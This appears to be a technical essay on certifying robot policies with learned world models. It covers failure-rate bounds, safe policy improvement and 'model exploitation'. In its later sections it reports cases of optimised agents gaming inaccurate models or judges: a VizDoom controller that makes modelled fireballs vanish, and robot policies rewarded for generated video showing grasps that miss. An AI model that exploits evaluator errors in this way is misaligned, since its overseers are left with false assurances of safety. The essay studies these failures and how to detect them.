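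The 2024 experiments also compare computed probabilities with observed ones. An agent crosses a grid of rooms with moving adversaries, using a policy for each exit direction and a planner that chooses among them. The transition losses were between 0.48 and 0.78. With nine rooms and three lives, the discounted probability of reaching the goal was 0.43 in the model and 0.01 over 30 runs in the grid. About 70% of the runs did reach the goal, so most of the gap must arise because the agent reaches the goal far sooner in the model than in the grid. Part of the gap may come from the planner, which sends the agent into rooms under conditions that differ from those in training, so this isn't purely a case where the policy and its conditions stay the same.

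### Testing the policy directly

The engineers can bound the failure rate much more simply by testing the policy directly. If a policy fails in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After n fresh runs without a failure, the engineers can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n. For a limit of 0.1%, they need 3,000 such runs. The test needs no model, discounting or Markov assumption, but the runs must be independent and deployment must look like the test.

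Reaching the same limit through the averaged bound takes far more data. With γ = 0.99, the engineers would have to know L_P to within 0.00001. By Delgrange and colleagues' sampling formula, this takes about 21 billion steps at 95% confidence, or more than 200 million runs of 100 steps. Their 2021 experiments measured the losses to within 0.01. At γ = 0.99, that margin alone adds 0.99 to the bound, so even a measured loss of zero would have left the failure probability almost undetermined.

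That formula overstates the data needed when errors are rare, so a fairer comparison uses the 3/n rule for both the model and the direct test. Suppose the model predicts every transition in T fresh steps with certainty and is always right. If the engineers treat the steps as independent, they can conclude that L_P is at most 3/T, and they need 300,000 steps to bring 99 × 3/T below 0.1%. That is 3,000 runs of 100 steps, the same number of runs as the direct test needs, and it is enough only if the model predicts every step perfectly.

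In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) use this kind of direct testing in a simulator. They aim for 99% confidence that the policy breaks its safety constraints, or falls short of a stated reward, in at most 1% of scenarios. By the arithmetic above, 459 scenarios without a failure are enough. Their policies for a cart-pole and a quadrotor passed, while standard reinforcement learning policies violated the constraints in 2.6% to 48% of scenarios even in the smaller of two test regions.

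Such a certificate is still about the simulator in which the runs took place. Curcio and colleagues tested two quadrotor policies from an early stage of training, certified for a small region of starting states, in a more detailed simulator, and neither completed the course. The final policies, certified for a region about 224 times as large, completed the course on the real quadrotor, even with a fan blowing at it. The early policies may have left their small region during the course, so their failure doesn't refute their certificates, but it does show how little those certificates covered.

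### What a model can add

A model helps most clearly with rare combinations of events. Suppose a robot crashes only if its brakes respond late while a forklift blocks the crossing, and in 10,000 runs each event happens 10 times but never both at once. A model that treats the events as independent multiplies 1/1,000 by 1/1,000 and gives one crash in a million runs. A direct test would need three million runs to support that figure.

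The gain comes entirely from assuming that late braking and blocked crossings are independent. Forklifts coming in from the rain might wet the floor, which would make the two tend to coincide. The engineers saw no coincidence in 10,000 runs, so they can exclude a rate above 3 in 10,000, but that limit is 300 times the model's figure. They rely on the Markov assumption in a similar way when they use one-hour runs to compute the crash probability for a month. If the state doesn't include brake wear, the robot in the model has new brakes all month.

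A model can also answer questions that nobody had in mind when collecting the data. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez consider this the main strength of their method, since a user can check any property on the finished model. But direct testing is nearly as flexible for properties visible in the stored runs. To test 20 properties at once with 95% confidence in all the results, the engineers replace 3/n with about 6/n, so they need 6,000 runs to get the same bound that 3,000 runs give for one property. A model is needed when the runs don't contain the answer, for instance because they are too short or start somewhere else. A verifier can start the robot at the entrance to the shortcut instead of the loading dock, but the result then depends on the model's predictions for a state with almost no data.

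### Why validation needs fresh runs

Whatever the engineers want from the model, they have to measure its error on runs that they didn't use to fit it. Suppose the runs used to fit the model include 1,000 states that the robot visited once each, and that it has a 50% chance of stopping in time in each state. A model based on counts gives a probability of 1 to whichever outcome occurred, so its error in these states is zero when measured on the same runs, but its true error is 0.5. A large neural network can memorise its training data in much the same way. The sampling formula for L_P also assumes that the model was fixed before the steps took place.

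The engineers could fit the model to 7,000 of their 10,000 runs and keep 3,000 for validation. If none of those 3,000 runs contains a crash, they establish that the recorded policy's failure rate is at most 0.1%, without using the model. Data good enough to validate the model for this policy also test the policy directly.

Validation runs lose their value with repeated use. If the engineers adjust the model after a poor result and check it again on the same 3,000 runs, they are partly fitting the model to those runs. Curcio and colleagues avoid this by restarting verification with new scenarios whenever they change the policy. Even with new scenarios, an unsafe policy can pass by chance. If the engineers try 20 unsafe policies that each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

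### Correcting simulated runs with real ones

A few fresh real runs can also correct the results of many simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this for robot arms, where researchers often judge a policy by 20 to 40 real trials. They draw many situations (objects and their positions) at random, simulate the policy in all of them, and also run the real robot in a random subset. Their estimate is the average simulated score plus the average of real score minus simulated score over the situations run both ways.

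In the warehouse, for example, deliveries might be late in 4% of 10,000 simulated runs. The engineers repeat 200 of these deliveries with the real robot and find that 8% are late, compared with 5% of the same 200 in simulation. They add this difference of 3 percentage points to the original 4%, which gives an estimate of 7%. The estimate is unbiased however poor the simulator is, and the method of Badithela and colleagues gives a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials. The situations must be independent draws from the distribution the robot will work in. A learned world model can replace the simulator if the engineers haven't used the paired runs to fit it.

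How many real trials this saves depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trial outcomes. If a task succeeds half the time, a single real trial has a variance of 0.25. If simulation and reality disagree in a fraction d of the pairs, equally often in each direction, the difference between them has a variance of d. At 10% disagreement, the engineers need about 60% fewer real trials for the same precision. At 25% they save none, and above 25% using the simulator makes the estimate less precise. Badithela and colleagues saved 20 to 25% of their real trials, and also describe a case where the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

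If the verifier has proved that the policy never crashes in the model, every simulated run has a crash score of 0, so the simulated average is 0 and the correction equals the crash rate in the real runs. After 200 real runs without a crash, the engineers can conclude that the crash rate is at most 1.5%, but they could have concluded the same without the model.

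## How far can the policy change before the proof stops applying?

Engineers usually change a policy after fitting a world model to it. They repair it if the verifier finds a run that ends in a crash, and retrain it if deliveries are slow. Some robots also plan while they work, by trying several actions in the world model and taking the one with the best predicted outcome. Any effective repair changes what the robot does in some state it visits, and usually where it goes next, but the model was fitted to rollouts of the old policy.

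In 2012 Ross and Bagnell expressed this mismatch as a single number, c. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of a pair's share of the new policy's visits to its share of the data. The model's average error under the new policy is at most c times its average error on the data. Their bound on the new policy's real performance includes this product, and they give an example where the bound holds with equality.

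The corridor robot spends one step in ten million in the shortcut. A policy that takes the shortcut on every 100-step run spends one step in a hundred there, which is 100,000 times as often, so c is 100,000. The model's average error of 0.00000003 on the old data becomes 0.003 for the new policy. Multiplying by 99, as in the averaged bound for an unchanged policy, gives about 0.3, which is the shortcut's true crash probability. If the old policy never enters the shortcut, c is infinite, and the new policy can be arbitrarily worse than the old one.

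Nobody can compute c while collecting the data, because the optimiser hasn't chosen the new policy yet. When engineers collect data only once, Ross and Bagnell often find it best to spread it evenly over all states and actions, if the system allows that. Then c can't exceed the number of state-action pairs, but for a whole building that number is still very large.

### A harmful region that looks rewarding

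*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) studies safe policy improvement, which means updating a policy with a guarantee that the new one isn't substantially worse than the old. It describes two ways an update based on a learned model can fail.

In one example, an agent can go to a region where it earns a reward of 1 at every step, or to a harmful region where every action earns a negative reward. The old policy almost never takes the action that leads to the harmful region, so the data contain very little about it. The model wrongly assigns a reward of 20 to a state there. The best policy in the model therefore goes straight to the harmful region, and in reality it does worse than the old policy.

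As with the shortcut, the average error barely reveals the problem, because so few recorded steps fall in the harmful region. But this model's error also steers the policy towards that region, whereas the warehouse model only missed a danger.

### Differences that the old policy could ignore

In the other example, the old policy visits all the states, but the model's encoder gives two of them, A and B, the same code. From the start state, the agent moves to A with probability 1 − ε and to B with probability ε. The shared code is reasonable for the old policy, which nearly always takes the same action in both states and gets almost the same value from each. The alternative action gives a reward of 2 in A and −2/ε in B.

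Suppose ε is 0.1, so the alternative gives a reward of −20 in B. If the data contain five tries of the alternative, there is a 59% chance that all five happened in A. In that case, the model predicts a reward of 2 for the shared code, and an optimiser will choose the alternative every time. The true average reward is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2. With many more tries, the model would learn this average and the optimiser would avoid the alternative, but it would still not find the best policy, which takes the alternative only in A.

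Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez copy safety labels into the code. That would not help here, because neither A nor B is itself a crash, and they differ only in what follows an action that the old policy hardly ever took.

A policy can also create such a blind spot by behaving regularly. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding and illustrate it with a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal once, at the start, and can remember it. The signal determines which of two goals at the far end gives a reward of +1; the other gives −1. After training, the agent takes an upper path when the signal is green and a lower path when it is purple. Its location then reveals the signal, so it can forget the signal and still reach the correct goal.

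Suau and colleagues call a representation confounded if the prediction for an agent that the policy has brought to a given location differs from the prediction for an agent that someone has placed there, whatever its signal was. At the green goal, the first agent's reward is always +1, while the second agent's can be +1 or −1.

Agents trained with PPO, a standard method that learns only from the current policy's runs, were tested in a version of the maze where ice pushes the agent from one path to the other. Their scores on the icy version rose early in training and then fell as they settled on their two paths. Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from stored runs of earlier policies, did well in both versions when the store held 100,000 steps, but got worse on the ice when it held only the latest 10,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline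 in this maze, but random actions were not enough in another, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door.

These experiments tested policies in tiny grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic settings. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five earlier and later studies that report evidence of it. The same reasoning applies to a world model. A model that ignores the signal can predict every recorded step correctly, because in the data the upper path always leads to the right goal for a green signal. If engineers then change the policy so that it switches paths halfway, the verifier will find that the agent still earns +1 in the model, but in reality the agent will reach the wrong goal. The data cover every location on both paths, but no run combines a green signal with the lower path.

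Even full coverage may not be enough if the model is too simple to be right everywhere. In *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Local Misspecification*, Dong, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2023) give an example with several rooms, in each of which a different action leads to a permanent reward. Every available model has to treat all the rooms alike, so for each room some model predicts the right action, but no model does so for all of them. They prove that if one fits a model first and then plans in it, the resulting policy falls short of the best attainable return by at least (A − 1)γ²/(A(1 − γ)), where A is the number of actions. With ten actions and γ = 0.99, the shortfall is at least 88 out of an attainable 98. They instead choose the model and the policy together, and judge each model on data reweighted towards the states its policy would visit. Engineers who verify a changed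 policy could refit the model with such weights, though no weighting can make up for states that are missing from the data.

### How much each action probability may change

In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange and colleagues derive a bound for a changed policy that uses only the old policy's data. Let r be the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between the probability that the new policy takes an action and the probability that the old policy took it. The bound is

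|V_real − V_model| ≤ N · (L_R/γ + K_V · L_P) / (1/r − γ).

V_real and V_model are the new policy's expected discounted rewards from the starting state in the environment and in the model, respectively. N is the average number of steps per episode under the old policy. L_R and L_P are the average reward and transition errors over the old policy's visits. K_V limits how much the value in the model can differ between two codes, per unit of distance between them. It equals K_R/(1 − γK_P), where K_R and K_P limit the model's rewards and next-code probabilities in the same way.

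For the bound to hold, episodes must end and restart, γ must exceed 1/2, and K_P and the ratio r must both be below 1/γ. The ratio also has a lower limit of 2 − C, where C is its chosen upper limit, so no action may become much less probable. In every state, the new policy must give a positive probability to exactly the same actions as the old one.

The limit of 1/γ comes from the averaging argument for an unchanged policy. That argument gave D ≤ γ(L_P + D), where D is the average gap between the true and the modelled crash probability over the old policy's visits. If the new policy takes no action more than r times as often as the old one did in the same state, any average error over its actions is at most r times the old average. The inequality becomes D ≤ rγ(L_P + D), which limits D only if r is below 1/γ. In that case, D ≤ γL_P/(1/r − γ).

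For γ = 0.99, r must stay below about 1.0101. A robot that brakes with probability 0.60 in some state may raise that to 0.604 but not to 0.605, because its other actions share the remaining 0.40 and may lose only about 1% of it. If the ratio is 1.0101 at every step, a 100-step run becomes about 2.7 times as probable, but discounting divides the weight of its last step by about 2.7, which cancels the increase.

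The next table shows how fast the bound grows. Its last column applies the bound to the corridor robot, with 100 steps per run and a true average error of 0.00000003. Crash probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the same argument works for them with L_R = 0 and K_V = 1.

| Largest ratio r | 1/(1/r − γ) for γ = 0.99 | Bound on the error in crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 100 | 0.0003 |
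| 1.001 | 111 | 0.0003 |
| 1.005 | 199 | 0.0006 |
| 1.01 | 10,100 | 0.03 |
| 1.0101 or more | no bound | no bound |

The specification allows a crash probability of 0.001, so the engineers could certify changes up to a ratio of about 1.007. But they would need to know the average error to eight decimal places, which would take far more runs than testing the new policy directly. The bounds from the 2023 experiments were already too large to rule anything out for an unchanged policy, and changing the policy makes them larger.

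A smaller γ allows larger policy changes, but the specification then gives less weight to late crashes. At γ = 0.9, the limit on r is 1.11, and a crash after 50 steps counts only 0.005 times as much as an immediate one.

Under the condition on actions, the bound doesn't apply to any change to a deterministic policy, because the change introduces an action that the old policy never took. It also doesn't apply to any change that sends a robot into a shortcut that an interlock had always blocked. If the old policy takes the shortcut with a probability of 0.00001, the new policy may raise that to at most 0.0000101. A policy that always takes the shortcut exceeds that limit by a factor of about 100,000.

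### Many small steps

The engineers can still change the policy a lot overall if they collect new data after every small change. Delgrange and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, repeated updates within the allowed ratio steadily improve the policy and converge to the best one. The proof assumes that the first policy gives every action a positive probability and that each update uses the current policy's exact values.

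Raising the probability of the shortcut from 0.00001 to 0.5 would take almost 1,100 updates at γ = 0.99. With 10,000 runs per update, the engineers would almost certainly record a crash in the shortcut within the first 100 updates, while the robot was still entering it on fewer than 3 runs in 100,000. The model would therefore learn about the forklifts long before the policy relied on the shortcut. But it would learn about them from real crashes, and each proof would cover only the next small change to the policy.

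For a single update, another theorem in *Deep SPI* guarantees that the real improvement is at least the improvement in the model minus a margin

ζ = N · (L_R/γ + K_V · L_P) · (1/(1/r − γ) + 1/(1 − γ)).

The margin counts the model's error for both policies, since the engineers are comparing the two. For the corridor robot with r = 1.005, the margin is about 0.0009. That is 300 times the crash probability of 0.000003 that the engineers might want to reduce, so they can't use the theorem to certify any reduction. Another theorem covers the merged states. If the losses are small enough and r is below 1/γ, then with high probability states with similar codes also have similar values under the new policy.

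Delgrange and colleagues built a training algorithm on these results, also called DeepSPI. It adds the model's errors to PPO's objective, which already removes the incentive for large changes in action probabilities. They tested it in a maze modelled on the merged-state example. The agent enters the upper of two corridors 80% of the time and the lower one otherwise. At the end, a risky move brings a high reward in the upper corridor but a large loss in the lower. PPO gave both end cells the same code and chose the safe move, with a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI gave them different codes and reached about 8. Always making the risky move would have given a return of about −1.1.

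On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI scored higher overall than PPO and a version of PPO with the same model losses but no limit on how they change the policy. It also had a lower transition loss than the modified PPO. DreamSPI, a variant that improves the policy on imagined runs inside the model, had a lower median score than both baselines. DreamSPI is closest to the case that matters for verification, in which engineers optimise the policy in the model and then rely on the model's predictions. We can use game scores to judge whether the training method works, but not whether the bound is small enough to certify a policy.

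### When the model ranks two policies the wrong way round

An optimiser that searches freely through policies won't keep to a ratio of 1.01. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a wrong model can at least rank policies correctly in that case. It also formally defines "model exploitation", which became the usual term after work by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Janner and colleagues in 2019. Researchers had long used related terms such as "model bias".

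Let J_T(π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π when the next states follow the transition model T. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable, for a given reward and a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

If T is the environment and T′ is the learned model, π is better than π′ in the environment but worse than π′ in the model. When the only reward is −1 for a crash, the model ranks the more dangerous policy as safer.

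The main theorem concerns policy sets that contain an open subset, meaning that for some policy in the set, every sufficiently small adjustment of its action probabilities is in the set too. On such a set, any two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The proof compares the effects of small policy changes in the model and in reality. Suppose that raising the probability of a fast turn by one percentage point adds 2 units of value in reality and 1 in the model, while raising the probability of late braking by one point adds 1 in reality and 2 in the model. An engineer who adds a point of late braking and removes a point of fast turning then raises the value by 1 in the model but lowers it by 1 in reality. Such a trade exists wherever the directions of steepest improvement in the model and in reality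 differ. If the two directions agree throughout the open subset, the two rankings must be the same on the whole policy set. This is because the value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so its behaviour on a small region determines its behaviour everywhere.

Restricting the search to good policies doesn't prevent reversals, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies whose value is within a fixed distance of the best. It also holds for the set of all nearly deterministic policies. For a finite list of policies, a reversal isn't inevitable, but the paper reports finding no general condition that guarantees a useful model without reversals, and suggests that a simple one is unlikely to exist.

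A reversal does not necessarily produce a false certificate. If two policies have crash probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.000011, a model that ranks them in the wrong order may still be right that both are below 0.1%. The theorem proves that reversals exist, but not how large they are or whether an optimiser will find them. The paper lists this as a limitation and describes small, rare reversals as unlikely to matter for safety.

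### The safe horizon

To separate large reversals from small ones, the paper introduces a tolerance ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if some pair of policies differs by more than ε in each model, in opposite directions. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' next-state distributions, over all states and actions, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. No reversal larger than ε is then possible, on any set of policies, as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

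H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The derivation uses Lobel and Parr's tight version of the simulation lemma. If the model's error for each policy is at most B, a reversal by more than ε in both models is possible only if B exceeds ε. H is the horizon at which B equals ε.

With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps. For a horizon of 100 steps, the error must be at most about 0.0001. This limit is strict partly because the tolerance is fixed at 1, which is 9% of the maximum value at a horizon of 11 but only 1% at a horizon of 100. If the engineers accept reversals of 10% of the maximum at a horizon of 100, the error can be as large as about 0.001.

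The bound is often loose. In a three-state example with γ = 0.9, the largest reversals for two pairs of models were 0.66 and 4.35, while the bounds were 8.79 and 8.52. But the paper also constructs a pair of models that reaches the bound exactly, so tightening it would require further assumptions.

Unlike the bound in *Deep SPI*, the safe horizon doesn't limit how far the policy can change. But it depends on δ, the model's largest error for any state and action, which the old policy's rollouts can't establish. The warehouse model is wrong by at least 0.3 in the shortcut, so with a tolerance of 1 its safe horizon is at most 2.8 steps. If the data contain no trip through the shortcut, the engineers can't exclude an error of 1 there, and the horizon falls to 2. Even if they could test every state and action, and the model correctly predicted every outcome with certainty, they would need 30,000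 trials of each pair to show by the 3/n rule that the error is below 0.0001. For a building with 1,000 states and five actions, that is 150 million trials.

The results cover finite sets of states and actions, and the paper leaves continuous and partly observed environments to future work. A real robot's position and speed are continuous, so engineers must divide them into cells to use the formula. This can make δ large even when the robot has been everywhere. In the pole example, the coarse code made the model wrong by 0.9 on every tenth step. If the formula applies to such a model, that error and a tolerance of 1 give a safe horizon of about two steps.

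## How often do policies exploit the errors of learned models?

The exploitability theorem does not establish whether an optimiser will find policies that an inaccurate model misranks, or how large the error will be. Only experiments can settle these questions, and they have produced no general rate. In one well-known case a policy scored ten times as high in the model as in reality, while in another the two scores hardly differed. The outcome depends on how hard the optimiser searches, how many consecutive steps it relies on the model for, and whether the model is refitted as the policy changes.

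### Monsters that never shoot

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a scenario of the video game VizDoom entirely inside a learned model of the game. Monsters at the far end of a room shoot fireballs, which the agent has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

"World Models" (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) recorded 10,000 runs of a policy that moved at random in the video game Doom. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. This second network then replaced the game, and an evolutionary algorithm searched for a small controller that survived as long as possible in it.

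In early attempts, the agent found a way of moving that kept the modelled monsters from shooting at all in some runs. When a fireball began to form anyway, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller had an unusual advantage, because it received the model's internal memory as an input and could learn to manipulate it.

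The model gives probabilities for many possible next frames, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it draws from them. At a low temperature, it nearly always draws the most likely one. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and ran each controller 100 times in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
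|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random movement scores 210 in the real game, so the two controllers trained at the lowest temperatures did no better than random movement. A verifier that checked for an average survival of 750 steps in the same model would have approved both.

Exploitation explains only part of this gap. At a temperature of 0.10 the modelled monsters don't shoot, whatever the agent does, so almost any policy gets a nearly perfect score without having to find an exploit. This is the same kind of error as a warehouse model without forklifts. The vanishing fireballs are exploitation in the strict sense, because the controller had to learn the moves that made them vanish.

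At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller did better in the game than in training. At 1.30, the model was too hard for the controller to learn much from. Ha and Schmidhuber found the right setting by testing controllers in the real game, because nothing inside the model identifies it.

### Several models instead of one

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, tracked predicted and real performance during training. They used six simulated bodies, including a swimmer, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. In each round they ran the policy for 3,000 steps (6,000 for the humanoid), fitted a neural network to all the data collected so far, and optimised the policy using that network to simulate the environment. With a single model of the swimmer, the policy's predicted reward rose during a round while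 its real reward fell.

Kurutach and colleagues tried the usual defence against overfitting, which is to stop training when performance on held-out cases stops improving. They used held-out starting states and found this insufficient, because the same model still scored the policy and tended to make the same errors. Testing the model on held-out transitions doesn't solve the problem either, because those transitions come from the same regions as the training data, and the optimiser moves the policy to regions where data are scarce.

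They then fitted several models to the same data, with different initial weights and the training examples in a different order. Each simulated step used a model picked at random, and optimisation stopped when the policy was improving in fewer than 70% of the models. Real performance rose as the number of models increased from one to 5, 10 and 20, especially for the ant and the half-cheetah, whose movements are harder to model. The full method matched the best methods that use no model, with about a hundredth of the data.

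An ensemble does not protect against an error that all its members share. For example, twenty networks fitted to runs through the main corridor could all wrongly predict that a shortcut is empty.

In one of the paper's side experiments, using the policy's real performance to decide when to stop each round was, surprisingly, not the best approach. The paper explains that this check was too cautious and left no room for exploration, so the model ended up poorly trained. Some exploitation can therefore be useful during training, because it sends the policy to places where the model is wrong, and the next round of real data corrects the model there. But a safety proof usually concerns the policy from the last round, after which there is no more data to correct the model.

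### Failures that a perfect model doesn't cure

Researchers have also blamed model errors for failures with a different cause. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied methods that fit a model to a fixed data set, train a policy in it, and penalize the policy for entering states where the model is uncertain. They replaced the learned model with the true dynamics of the simulated robots, which should have helped if model errors were the only problem. The score instead fell by more than 80% on five of nine data sets. For one walking robot, it dropped from 88 to 7.

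The cause is how these methods use the model. To keep errors from adding up, they simulate only short runs, say of ten steps, from recorded states. The agent can reach some states only at the last step. The algorithm rates an action by its reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and it corrects a state's estimate only when a run continues from that state. No run continues from these last-step states, so their estimates can be far too high, and the optimiser steers the policy towards them. The inflated estimates then spread to other states, and the values grow without limit.

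Sims and colleagues also checked the rival explanation, that false rewards in the learned model caused the values they saw. Those rewards would have to be around 100 million, but they stayed below 10. In a small test environment with true dynamics, correcting the value estimates for 0.4% of the states removed the problem. In practice, they train several value estimates and use the lowest, which works with both learned and true dynamics.

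A verifier that simulates the policy's whole run in the model would not accept these inflated values, because it would compute the policy's poor performance directly. A verifier that simulates only ten steps and uses a learned value for the rest could accept them, as the optimiser did. Sims and colleagues add that learned models for these benchmarks are very accurate, so model errors may matter more elsewhere.

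*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) found little sign of exploitation in a planning method that seems prone to it. At every step, the planner adjusts a few candidate action sequences to raise the return that the model predicts, then carries out the first action of the best one. On a single task, swinging up a two-link arm, predicted and actual returns differed little on average over ten test episodes for each of three training runs. The paper suggests that planning only 15 steps ahead and replanning after each action limit the damage from wrong predictions. But the agent averaged only about 147 points out of a possible 1,000 on this task, so the result is weak evidence about policies that have learned to score highly.

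A related agent's value estimates on a harder task, making a simulated dog run, were too high early in training and too low at the end. Spieler and Behnke also took value networks from an agent that had trained without planning and applied them to runs of a much better policy. The networks gave almost the same low value to every run. Errors outside the training data can be pessimistic or optimistic, but an optimiser selects the optimistic ones.

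### Robots that train in generated video

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and return arm movements. They first learn by imitating people. Some developers then improve them by trial and error in a video model, which generates what the cameras would show after each movement. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, names model exploitation as the failure mode of using world models this way.

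*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a policy comes to exploit a video model's errors. The model shows the gripper closing on an object and lifting it, while the same movements on the real robot miss. A network that judges the generated video records a success, so training reinforces the movements that miss. The model's errors grow over a run, because each new frame depends on earlier generated frames. They also grow over training, because the policy moves away from the behaviour in the model's data.

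These researchers fit the video model to 1,500 runs of the starting policy and train the policy in it. They then collect another 1,000 runs with the changed policy, refit the model and train the policy again. They also start some of the imagined runs shortly before a critical moment, such as a grasp that recently failed, so the model has fewer steps in which to go wrong.

Jiang and colleagues tested their method in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator that stands in for the real world. The starting policy succeeded in 40.5% of attempts. Using all 2,500 runs for direct trial and error in LIBERO raised this to 44.6%. With the same number of runs, WMPO, an earlier method that fits its video model once, reached 50.9%, and Jiang and colleagues' method reached 69.5%. On the longest tasks, WMPO did not improve on the starting policy's 13.8%, while Jiang and colleagues' method reached 35.8%.

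In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) later reran this method without refitting, as a baseline for their own. Success on the three groups of shorter tasks rose from 49% to 61%, compared with 49% to 81% on the same groups when Jiang and colleagues used refitting. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, so refitting probably explains only part of the gap. Another survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), describes a system called World-VLA-Loop that also feeds the changed policy's runs back into the model. According to the survey, this is because a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits.

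Chen and colleagues keep the model fixed and lower the reward for generated video that a separate network rates as unreliable. This brought success to 64%. To test that network, people examined 50 short clips of generated video and found hallucinations in 18 of them, though one test set this small can't establish a general rate. On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 27 of 40 before training in generated video, a difference that chance could easily explain.

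All these methods raised the average success rate, so hallucinations reduced the benefit of training in a model but didn't cancel it. The average success rate doesn't measure safety, though, because a policy can learn to pick up more objects and also hit the table more often.

### Repairing the model with people's judgements

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, try to remove a model's errors before a policy can exploit them. Their idea is that a person who couldn't demonstrate the right behaviour can still see that an imagined agent has walked through a wall. The person compares two short imagined sequences and picks the more realistic one. If the model gives the sequences log-probabilities ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, the method treats the chance that the person picks the first as

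1 / (1 + exp(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)),

and adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. People have to judge realism, not success, because an agent that walks through walls reaches its goal sooner.

Learning a model from scratch this way took about a million comparisons to match learning from 1,000 recorded transitions. Repairing an existing model took far fewer comparisons, particularly when they came from states where three copies of the model disagreed. In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 comparisons from such states raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number from randomly chosen states raised it to 93.2%. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, randomly chosen comparisons made the model slightly worse.

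In these experiments, a program answered the questions by consulting the true dynamics. No people took part, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues list as a limitation. They measured prediction errors but did not test whether a policy could still exploit the errors that remained. In a maze, a single wall that the model wrongly lets the agent walk through may be enough for a policy to exploit. People can only correct what looks wrong to them, and a generated video of an empty warehouse shortcut looks realistic, so nobody would mark it as an error.

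### Ranking policies and predicting their success rates

Robotics researchers also use video models to evaluate policies trained elsewhere. The policy acts, the model generates the next images, and a person or another AI model judges from the video whether the robot completed the task. The researchers then compare these success rates with real ones.

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still be wrong about how often each one succeeds. The Pearson correlation r, which most of these studies report, is 1 whenever predicted and real success rates lie on a rising straight line. A simulator that added 20 percentage points to every policy's success rate would still have an r of 1. Another measure, the mean maximum rank violation, measures only ranking errors. For each policy, researchers take the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly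 ranks above or below it. They then average these differences over all policies, and 0 is a perfect result.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) reports a large test of this kind at Google DeepMind, with more than 1,600 real trials. The team adapted the video model Veo 2 to predict what four cameras would show when a two-armed robot moves. On familiar tasks, they compared eight versions of a policy in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, using eight-second runs. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones.

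Several simulators from 2026 also do well on relative performance:

- *RoboWorld* (2026) closely reproduced the ranking of eight policies on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots, with 100 hours of computing on one type of graphics processor. The correlation improved with the number of trials.
- *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an r of 0.983 for six RoboArena policies with 90 sessions each, and a mean maximum rank violation of 0.002.
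- *Physical Canvas* (2026) raised its average r from 0.60 to 0.89 by adding information about physical state to the model's training.

The RoboArena figure of 0.983 comes from an easier test than most. The model received the actions that the policy had taken in the real session, so the model's errors couldn't affect what the policy did next. In WorldGym, an earlier test with three policies and 17 tasks, the policy reacts to the generated images. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) uses that test and notes that the same policy can therefore take different actions in different world models. A safety proof about a whole run also has to account for this feedback between model and policy.

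Good results in one laboratory may not carry over to another. Choromanski and colleagues cite Ctrl-World, a video model from 2025, as part of the evidence that video models can predict real performance on familiar tasks. *ProWorld* (2026) tested Ctrl-World on 12 combinations of policy and task and found a correlation (r) of only 0.33, compared with 0.95 for its own new model.

Predicted success rates are less reliable than rankings. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested two models, and both made the tasks easier than they really were. *ProWorld* includes a formula for its errors. With all rates in percent, the best straight line through its results is

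predicted rate = 0.82 × real rate + 10.5.

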